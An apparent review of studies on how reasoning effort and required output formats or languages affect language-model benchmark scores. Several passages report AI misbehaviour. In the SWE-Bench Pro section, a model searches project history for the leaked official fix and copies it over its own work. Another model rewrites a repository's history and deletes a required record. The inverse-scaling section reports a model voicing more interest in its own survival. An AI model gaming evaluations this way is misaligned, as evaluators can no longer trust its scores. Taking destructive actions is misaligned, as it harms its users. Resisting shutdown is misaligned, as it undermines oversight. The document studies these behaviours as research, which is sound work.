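An attempt in this study counts as successful if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. The curves therefore can never fall, and they can rise without any improvement in reasoning, because each new answer is another chance to be right.

Repeated submissions did raise scores. The gain from the first submission to the best level reached was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

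Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule that answer out, which it might not have done by thinking longer. A coding agent can often get similar feedback by running tests, but someone who asks an expert question usually has no such check, so the higher figure is less relevant to ordinary use.

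McFadyen and colleagues checked how much the scoring rule mattered by counting only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The conclusions from comparing long attempts with several short ones did not change.

In those comparisons, the results depended on how the model spent its tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 41.7% of the time. When ten independent attempts split the same number of tokens, at least one succeeded 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%, so splitting the budget helped very little.

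The study is therefore good evidence that models can do more when they can keep working and try again. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, because each call was limited to 16,000 tokens throughout. McFadyen and colleagues chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, so more reasoning per call might not have helped on that test.

### Eight models at different effort settings

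*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the reasoning itself. It changed the effort setting of eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and tools the same. Each attempt at a question from AIME 2026 (competition maths) or GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) took a single model call. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro needed an agent, and each model ran every task once at each setting.

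The table shows the percentage correct for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Model and test | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AIME 2026 | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Luna, GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
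| Sol, GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |

Luna improved with each increase in effort. Sol got most of its gain on the two single-call tests from the move to low effort, after which it could gain at most three more points on AIME. A tester who tried only Sol on AIME might conclude that effort above "low" is wasted, even though it helped Luna.

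Switching reasoning off didn't always give the lowest score. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with thinking off and 72.3% at low effort. Low effort may also have shortened the steps in Claude's visible answer, since Anthropic's effort setting affects the whole response.

The clearest evidence that more effort helps comes from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four published runs per task at each effort setting. Sun and colleagues used these runs to estimate how often a model would succeed if it could retry once after a failure. Sol would solve 59.6% of the tasks at low effort and 79.9% at extra high, while Luna would go from 2.8% to 70.6%. Both settings allow the same number of tries, so extra chances can't explain the difference. But the effort setting also changes how many calls an agent makes, so longer reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

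With a larger reasoning budget, a model can fail tasks that it solved with a smaller one, even when its average score rises. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high and failed eight that it had solved. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each task had one run per setting. Inkling, an open model, solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low.

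The benchmarks' rules may also have lowered scores at high effort. Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task, and a model that thinks for longer is more likely to reach that limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a repair that passed every test still counted as a failure if the run cost more than $5. Both rules are reasonable for a buyer who cares about time and money, but they can cause a correct solution to be scored as a failure.

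### Cost and the number of calls

Sun and colleagues measured waste only on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort can't add successes. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. On Terminal-Bench, it rose 2.5-fold. The largest increase for any model was 42-fold, from its lowest setting to its highest.

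Part of the increase came from rereading. Sol made an average of 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra high, and an agent rereads its earlier work on every call. If each call adds s tokens to the record, then over n calls the model reads about

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. Going from 14.7 calls to 28.4 should therefore multiply the reading by about 3.6. Sol's charges for input actually rose from $0.17 to $0.60, or about 3.5-fold. The close match is partly luck, because calls differ in length and the formula uses averages.

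The same effect can make switching reasoning off expensive. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Running with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much as low effort, because input charges rose about twelvefold and outweighed the saving on reasoning tokens.

For an agent, "no reasoning" limits what the model writes within each call but not how many calls it makes. The model can run a command, read the error message and try something else instead of working out the problem in advance. A score from this condition measures how well the model does when it can replace thinking with trial and error, so the number of calls should be reported with the score.

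Sun and colleagues also tried a policy that starts at the lowest reasoning effort and moves to the highest only after a check shows that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using extra high effort, this policy raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and the policy works only where a reliable check exists.

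### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Higher effort also changed how the agents solved problems. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to repair real software, and the original test environment contained the project's history. That history could include the repair the developers eventually made, which Sun and colleagues call the reference fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort.

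In one task, Sol with reasoning off wrote a correct repair from the description and the code. At extra high effort it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official repair and replaced its own repair with a copy. It checked that the two files matched exactly before submitting. Both runs passed, but the first cost $0.19 and the second cost $1.00.

Sun and colleagues closed the leak by removing the history and blocking most internet access. They then ran the same 44 tasks again:

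| Sol on SWE-Bench Pro | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the leak | 65.9% | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Leak closed | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Moving from low to extra high effort appeared to add 16 points when the leak was open, but added nothing once it was closed. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra high effort, compared with 9.1% at low, although the restrictions blocked these attempts.

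The score with reasoning off also fell by 23 points, so the leak probably helped that setting as well as the high ones. Such differences are uncertain with 44 tasks and one run each.

For the other models, more reasoning effort can still raise the score once the leak is gone. The next table gives the change in score from each model's lowest reasoning setting to the highest one tested. GLM-5.2's lowest reasoning setting is "high", so the table covers only its change from "high" to "max".

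| Model | Gain with the leak (points) | Gain with the leak closed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.0 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | −11.4 |

With the internet blocked, the average gain from higher effort fell from about 26 points to about 8, which suggests that roughly two-thirds of the apparent benefit depended on the leak. The leak may account for somewhat less, because the block may also have cut off legitimate help such as documentation. Testers who compare effort settings should check what the agents did as well as their scores, because a model with more time to search is more likely to find a leaked answer.

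Higher effort also led agents to check their work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that it solved at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. But a model can check the wrong thing. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository, it checked more at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the test required. It passed the same task at lower effort.

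### Tasks built to make longer reasoning fail

Some researchers have looked for tasks on which more reasoning does harm. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built four kinds:

- **Counting with distractions.** A question mentions an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about the variety of the apple, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models ignored the distractions better but were misled when a question resembled a well-known problem.
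- **Prediction with misleading clues.** The model predicts a student's grade from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. With longer reasoning, models relied less on sensible clues such as study time and more on weak ones.
- **Logic puzzles.** The model has to combine many clues about who has what. Models tended to lose focus as their reasoning grew.
- **Questions about AI risk.** The model answers questions about matters such as being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer, which is a change in behaviour and not a loss of accuracy.

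Delay can't explain these results, because the questions don't change while the model thinks. Noise is also unlikely to explain a pattern that appeared in several models and tasks. The strength of the evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors depends on how the researchers varied its length. In some tests they asked for more or less reasoning, which gives fairly good evidence. In others they let the model choose how long to reason and compared its longer responses with its shorter ones. This evidence is weaker because mistakes can also make a response longer.

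Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so the results don't show how common it is. The scoring rule in the AI Security Institute's study would hide it, because a model still gets credit for a right answer if further reasoning leads it to a wrong one.

### CaveBench

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning effort had opposite effects on two models. The test uses 20 simulated pieces of physics equipment. The model sees seven images from inside the equipment and has to work out which outside controls someone operated at each of six steps. It gets credit only if all six steps are right.

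On 200 of these questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0% (from 31 correct answers to 16). Lin and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may lead a model to consider more details of the images and misread them.

A token limit is at least as plausible a cause. Lin and colleagues capped Gemini's initial output at 6,144 tokens and Sol's at 8,192, at every effort setting. High effort may have made Gemini hit its cap before answering, in which case it got only one more request, at low effort and with at most 2,048 tokens. Counting how many of Gemini's responses hit the cap at each setting would show how much of the fall the cap explains.

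Delay can't explain the drop, because the images don't change. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation either, because a drop of 15 correct answers is a little over twice the standard error if the two runs are independent. Results for individual pieces of equipment are much less reliable. Sol's score fell from 70% to 50% on one of them, but this is a difference of only two answers out of ten.

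### LOLPlay

Time spent thinking is a direct disadvantage when the task continues in the meantime. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in the video game *League of Legends*, such as reaching a certain level or defeating an opponent. The model sees a screenshot and replies with mouse and keyboard actions, and the game continues while it thinks. Each task has a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes and a maximum of 100 responses.

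| Model | Effort | Tasks completed (of 36) | Average response time | Average responses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 9 | 7.5 s | 43.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 9 | 8.4 s | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 6 | 16.7 s | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 5 | 8.9 s | 42.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 4 | 11.4 s | 33.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 4 | 10.3 s | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Low | 2 | 2.8 s | 89.8 |
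| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Medium | 1 | 3.1 s | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 4.7 s | 77.0 |

In one of Astra's runs, a single response took 144.6 seconds. While Astra was reasoning about a screenshot of its character in a fight, the character won part of the fight and then died, so even good reasoning would have been out of date. By the next screenshot, the game was showing an inactivity warning at the spot where Astra had clicked to continue the fight.

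Slower responses are the most natural explanation for Astra's lower score at high effort. Its responses took more than twice as long as at low effort, and it ran out of time on 23 of the 36 tasks. Response time explains the other models' results less well. Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium and completed the same number of tasks. At low and medium effort, DeepSeek usually reached the limit of 100 responses before it ran out of time, and in one recorded game it kept clicking in the wrong places.

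Noise could explain all of these differences. Each model played each task only once per setting, and with 36 tasks, chance could easily produce a gap between nine successes and six. All three models completed fewer tasks at high effort than at low, but if effort had no effect, all three would still change in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Yu therefore does not claim that delay caused the decline. Repeating the runs and pausing the game while the model thinks would test this directly, because a decline caused by delay should then disappear.

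## Does a required format or language lower accuracy?

A required format can lower accuracy, most of all when it interferes with the model's reasoning. When a tester asks for a short JSON object with room for reasoning steps before the answer, some recent commercial models lose no accuracy, while smaller open models typically lose a few points. (JSON stores text and numbers under named fields so that a program can read them.) Accuracy falls much further when the format puts the answer before the steps, requires so much text that the response runs out of tokens, or leaves no room for reasoning.

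### Four ways to restrict the form

| Restriction | What the tester does | What the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Describes the format in the prompt | Ignore the format, or write other text around it |
| Constrained decoding | Blocks every token that would break the format | Write anything the format has room for |
| Forced tool call | Accepts only a call to a function, such as one that submits an answer | Fill in the function's fields, usually with no text before them |
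| Required form of reasoning | Prescribes the language or layout of the steps | Reason, but not in its usual way |

Testers who use constrained decoding usually also ask the model for the required format, because a model that hasn't been told the format tends to write nonsense when software blocks most of its tokens.

At each step of constrained decoding, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

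new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose a model is filling in a JSON object and the next token must be part of a number. The model gives the word "First" a probability of 60%, the digit 2 a probability of 30% and the digit 9 a probability of 10%. The software blocks "First", so 2 rises to 75% (0.30 ÷ 0.40) and 9 to 25%. Without the block, the model would probably have started to explain its work, but now it has to output a digit instead.

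Blocking one token at a time can also distort the probabilities of complete outputs. Suppose the model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but the only valid continuation after A has a probability of 1%, while the continuation after B is certain. Among complete valid outputs, those starting with A should make up about 8% (0.009 ÷ 0.109), yet token-by-token blocking produces them 90% of the time. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) describe research that tries to correct this distortion, based on the assumption that the decoder causes most of the loss in accuracy. They set out to test that assumption.

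### Where the answer field goes

The order of two fields can decide whether a format leaves any room for reasoning. Here are two invented responses to the cafeteria problem (23 apples, minus 20, plus 6):

```
{"reasoning": "23 - 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9", "answer": 9}

{"answer": 27, "reasoning": "23 - 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9"}
```

Both responses are valid JSON with the same fields, but in the second, the model wrote its answer, 27, before any reasoning steps. This order makes the test a direct-answer test, even if the prompt includes an instruction to think carefully.

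In an early study of formats, *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to join the last letters of several words, so that "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" becomes "oyaa". GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. Every JSON-mode response put the answer before the reason.

Leaving out the reasoning field altogether can also lower accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked GPT-4o to solve hard competition problems and reply with only a JSON object containing the answer. The model scored 17.0%, compared with 58.7% when the object also had a reasoning field before the answer.

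The answer-only request lowered the score of GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, surprisingly little, to 53.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.7%. Both models probably wrote out steps before the object despite the instruction, since a model that answers such problems directly is unlikely to triple the score of a larger model in the same family. Checking the length of the responses would show whether they did.

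### The first large study and the reply

Tam and colleagues tested five models of the time under three levels of format restriction. The strictest was JSON mode. At the middle level, the prompt requested the format, and at the loosest, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer. They used nine variations of each prompt because small changes in wording can shift scores. On reasoning tasks, stricter restrictions generally lowered scores. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, JSON mode often did as well as ordinary language or better, perhaps because it kept the model to the permitted options.

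The biggest drop was on GSM8K. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in ordinary text and 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields. When the prompt also specified the fields, it averaged 23.4%, and scores varied widely between prompts.

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors, where a program can't read the output, are not the main cause of such losses. This is clearly right for some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.0% to 49.3% on the same problems, although only about 0.1% of its JSON was unreadable. The argument is much weaker for Claude 3 Haiku. In their own error table, 60% of its JSON responses on GSM8K had parsing errors, which is close to its 63-point fall.

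The developers of Outlines, a library for constrained decoding, disputed the study's conclusion. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the reply by Will Kurt, who reran the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results. Kurt blamed the original prompts, which had not given the model equivalent instructions with and without structured output.

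One of the original study's own results also counts against the idea that stricter formats lower accuracy more. GPT-4o mini had a newer mode that guaranteed valid JSON with the exact fields the developer specified. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% in this mode, 87.0% in plain JSON mode and 94.6% in ordinary language. On all three reasoning tasks, the stricter mode beat both plain JSON mode and a request for the format in the prompt. This may be because a specification can fix the order of the fields, which plain JSON mode leaves to the model.

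### Does the loss come from the prompt or the decoder?

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of constrained decoding by running the same questions in three conditions. The model answered freely in the first, the prompt asked for a format in the second, and the third used the same prompt as the second with constrained decoding. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second is the effect of the request, and any further drop in the third is the effect of constrained decoding.

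The experiment covered six open and four commercial models on MATH-500 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a reasoning section followed by an answer section. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks and all available formats, with thinking switched off.

| Model | Free answer | Change when requested (points) | Change when also enforced (points) |
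|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

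All six open models lost accuracy on average, while three of the four commercial models lost none when the prompt merely asked for a format. Across the open models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.3% with the request and to 55.7% with constrained decoding as well:

total loss = 4.2 points (request) + 1.6 points (decoder) = 5.8 points

The request therefore accounts for about 72% of the loss on average. Lee and colleagues also compared 72 combinations of model, test and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present with the request alone. The request's share of the loss varies by model, and for OLMo 3 7B, the decoder added almost as much loss as the request had caused.

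Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy didn't rise. This suggests that broken formatting didn't cause the wrong answers.

Scoring still mattered a great deal on MATH-500. The scoring program marked "10%" wrong when the correct answer was listed as "10", and such failures were more common in structured responses than in free ones. When Lee and colleagues replaced the program with a language model that compared the meaning of the answers, the average loss on that test fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

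### Shorter answers and random changes

Requiring a format often shortens the reasoning too. In about 110,000 pairs of responses to the same question, the structured response was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer. Format test results should therefore include token counts.

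Some of the answers, however, probably changed because of randomness in the models' responses rather than the format. About 24% of the questions that the models had answered correctly in free text became wrong after the format request. Since 61.5% of the free-text answers were correct, these errors alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points (0.24 × 61.5). The net loss was only around 4 points, so the models must have gained about 11 points on other questions. The models chose tokens with some randomness and answered each question only once per condition, so many of the changes in both directions would probably have occurred between two free-text runs. Repeating the free-text condition would show how many.

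### Reasoning first and formatting second

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by calling the model twice, first to answer with no mention of a format, then to rewrite that answer in the required one. Compared with doing both in one call, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly worsened two.

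Thinking mode had a similar effect in a single call. It improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. Most models lost little or no accuracy to the format when they could think first. The format request seems to have little influence on the thinking itself, since at most 3% of the sentences in the thinking contained words about formatting.

Separating content from formatting helped less with writing tasks. A request for LaTeX, a typesetting language, lowered a judge model's rating of Qwen3-8B's essays and other texts by 13.7 points. The loss was still 10.1 points after Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands before judging, so the presence of the commands explains only part of it. Having the model write freely and convert the text afterwards reduced the loss to 6.1 points, but switching on thinking hardly reduced it.

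The second call seems to change more than the answer's format. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher after the rewrite than with its free answers. The model may have corrected mistakes while rewriting, or stated an answer that the scoring program had missed.

With thinking on, truncation is another likely reason. Each call was capped at 8,192 output tokens. OLMo 3 7B scored 51.7% on the logic puzzles with thinking and 69.3% without, and the second call raised the score with thinking by about 14 points. The separate answering step in *The Coupling Tax* recovered answers from unfinished reasoning in much the same way. Some of the accuracy regained in the second call was therefore probably lost to the token limit rather than the format.

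### Long templates on hard mathematics

Requiring a format did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy in the tests above. But in Fan's experiment with 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. The two studies used very different templates. Lee and colleagues asked for reasoning and an answer. Fan's 1,774-character prompt asked the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known and unknown value with its unit, warn of pitfalls, give a sanity check for each step and describe an alternative method.

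A long prompt with many demands could lower accuracy in any format. To measure this, Fan wrote a prose version that asked for almost the same content under plain headings. Any drop in accuracy from a simple request to think step by step to the prose version measures the effect of the extra demands, and any further drop from the prose version to JSON measures the effect of the format.

| Model | Simple request | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON | Cost of the demands | Cost of the format |
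|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 8.0 points | 28.2 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 8.6 points | 19.3 points |

These scores are averages over three runs on the same 100 problems. A score of 52.5% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Fan reports only 2.5 points because that figure covers only the variation between runs. Comparing two formats on the same problems is more precise, and chance can't explain gaps of 20 or 30 points, but gaps of three or four points are weak evidence of a real difference.

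### How much of the loss was truncation?

The output cap was 2,048 tokens, and Haiku hit it on 49 of the 100 problems in JSON. It got only four of those right. By the weighted average used earlier for truncation, it must have got about 95% of the other 51 right. Fan then raised the cap:

| Condition | Output cap | Responses that hit the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
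| Detailed JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Detailed JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Detailed JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

The larger cap recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points. Fan counts the remaining 4.7 points as evidence that formatting competes with reasoning for the model's capacity. But the prose version, which had no JSON at all, scored only 80.7%. With enough tokens, Haiku did at least as well in JSON as in detailed prose, so the extra demands could explain everything that was left. (The prose responses may have hit the lower cap too, which would make that comparison less favourable to JSON.)

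The results for GPT-4o mini are better evidence that requiring JSON can lower accuracy without truncation. None of its JSON responses hit the cap, and quadrupling the cap only raised its score from 34% to 36%. Its JSON responses averaged only 100 tokens more than its free answers (852 versus 752), even though they had to cover a dozen extra fields. Much of that text must have gone into restating the problem and filling in the template, which left less for the mathematics.

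Fan classified 81 problems that a model had solved in free text but failed in detailed JSON, and found that the mistakes differed between models. Most of Haiku's failures left out part of the reasoning, as a truncated response would, while more than half of GPT-4o's were arithmetic errors.

### JSON or the size of the template?

Fan's explanation is that a model must track brackets, quotation marks and field order, and that a model near its limits can't do this while solving a hard problem. A test with templates of different sizes doesn't support the claim about brackets.

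| Model | Simple request | JSON with one reasoning field | JSON with a list of steps | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Requiring JSON with a single reasoning field lowered accuracy by no more than a point in any of the four models. This version also requires brackets and quotation marks in the right places, but it doesn't have the long list of fields to fill in.

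The same result makes another of Fan's tests harder to interpret. In that test, the model first reasoned freely and then wrote JSON in the same response. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it had to put everything into the full template. But the delayed JSON had only three fields, and Haiku scored slightly higher with small templates and no delay, so its gain may have come from the smaller template. The evidence that delay helps is stronger for GPT-4o mini, which scored 56.7% with delayed JSON and 47.1% with a similar template that it had to fill in as it reasoned.

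### Did Sonnet really stay the same?

Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to follow a required format without losing accuracy. The main evidence is the contrast between Sonnet and Haiku, which were almost equally accurate without JSON. But when Fan later reran Sonnet with the full template, it scored 60% and 63% instead of the original 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure.

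That may be right, but the other Sonnet conditions stayed stable, so the change would have had to affect only the longest template. A rerun that counted truncated responses would help, because a model that began writing slightly longer answers could suddenly hit the cap. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that Sonnet is immune rests on one batch of runs.

"Spare capacity" is also hard to measure in advance. Sonnet and Haiku had nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy didn't predict which one the template would hurt. Fan points to efficiency instead. On 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. This difference does predict problems under a cap of 2,048 tokens, but simply because Haiku had fewer tokens left for the template.

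Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME exams, where its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). A drop of 4.0 points on GPQA Diamond wasn't significant either. The combined drop is significant, but Fan decided to combine the two tests after seeing the results.

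### Forced tool calls

The lowest score in Fan's study came from a forced function call. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the hard maths problems in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the full template and 10% when it had to reply with a function call. It wrote nothing before the call, so any reasoning had to go into the function's fields.

When the function was optional, the same model called it on only eight of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, which usually wrote out its reasoning and called the function in the same response, also scored 57%. Calling the function evidently did not hinder models that could reason first.

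Yuan and colleagues found the same for a function with a reasoning field before the answer field. GPT-4o scored 96.0% on GSM8K with this function, compared with 95.4% in free text. GSM8K problems are much easier than Fan's, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning field. Still, anyone who tests a model through forced tool calls should check whether it has somewhere to reason before it answers.

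### The study that found almost no effect

Yuan and colleagues report that formats had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested JSON, XML and YAML on eight sets of questions and counted each of the 24 combinations twice, once at the usual 5% significance level and once at the looser 10% level. The format had an effect in two combinations at the 5% level and three at the 10% level.

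"Causal" here refers to controlled changes in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues varied the format and, separately, the role the model had to play, which could be a standard one such as a maths teacher, or a chef, detective, judge or artist. They then tested whether results on the same questions differed. If a difference wasn't statistically significant, they classified the format as having no effect.

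If formats really made no difference, 24 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm, and at the 10% level two or three. The results are close to that. The few effects they found don't even point in the same direction:

| Task and format | Free text | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| Joining last letters, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Predicting whether code compiles, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% |

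But a result that isn't significant doesn't show that format has no effect. On a set of 40 questions about computer networks, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 33.0% with JSON, but that is too few questions to rule out chance. Other sets were so easy for GPT-4o that a required format was unlikely to lower its accuracy much.

The study is easier to reconcile with Fan's than it appears from the headline numbers. Its templates had one reasoning field followed by one answer field, and in Fan's test that arrangement did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy, even on hard problems. The study provides no evidence about long templates.

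The result also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on the swapped-objects task under JSON, while o3, a reasoning model, got every question right in all three formats. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on GSM8K under JSON, although this comparison included only questions it had answered in valid JSON.

Phi-3.5 mini's loss of accuracy depended on how Yuan and colleagues treated invalid JSON. On the questions where its JSON was always valid, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.9%. When they included every question and marked invalid JSON as wrong, it fell from 87.9% to 71.1%. Most of this larger drop came from Phi-3.5 mini's failure to write valid JSON. The smaller drop is closer to a measure of the effect on reasoning, but it could understate that effect because models may write valid JSON more often for easy questions.

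### Required reasoning languages

A tester can also require a model to reason in a particular language. DeepSeek-R1 always complied in the *ReasonIF* tests, but the prompts there specified the language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found that reasoning models often switched to English when a question was in another language. Prompting them to think in the user's language made them do so more often but lowered their accuracy. Additional training on just 100 examples reduced the language mismatch, although some loss of accuracy remained.

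Lower accuracy in a required language can come from the model's training or a token limit, so it doesn't show that the language is worse for reasoning. Suppose a model that learned to reason mostly in English must reason in Swahili. It has read less Swahili, so it may understand its own steps less well. It has also had little practice at long reasoning in Swahili, even if its Swahili is otherwise good. The same steps may also need more tokens, because models often split words from less common languages into more pieces. If a solution takes 1,400 tokens in English and 60% more in Swahili, the Swahili version needs 2,240. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, the model would finish only in English, and the tester would attribute the failure to the language when the cap had cut the solution off.

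The tester can rule out truncation by setting a generous length cap. Keeping the question in one language and changing only the language of the reasoning also helps, since otherwise a lower score could mean that the model misunderstood the question. It is harder to tell whether a lower score comes from the language itself or from a lack of practice reasoning in it. One way is to train copies of the same model on the same solutions, translated into each language, and then compare them again. If the gap closes after equal training, it came from unfamiliarity with that way of reasoning. If part of it remains, the cause could be the language itself, less of that language in the model's earlier training, or too little new practice. Qi and colleagues used 100 examples, which is probably too few to tell these causes apart.

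Formats allow a cleaner comparison because JSON and XML can contain exactly the same sentences. With constrained decoding on MATH-500, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy rose 2.2 points in JSON and fell 59.4 points in XML. It often filled the XML answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem. The older GPT-5 nano lost only 1.6 points in XML, so the format isn't inherently hard. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON, and that this training didn't carry over to XML.

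Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, also found signs that the effect depends on training. Across 11 models, constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text. On tasks that needed longer answers, it often hurt models further trained to follow instructions, possibly because it disrupted the way they had learned to answer.

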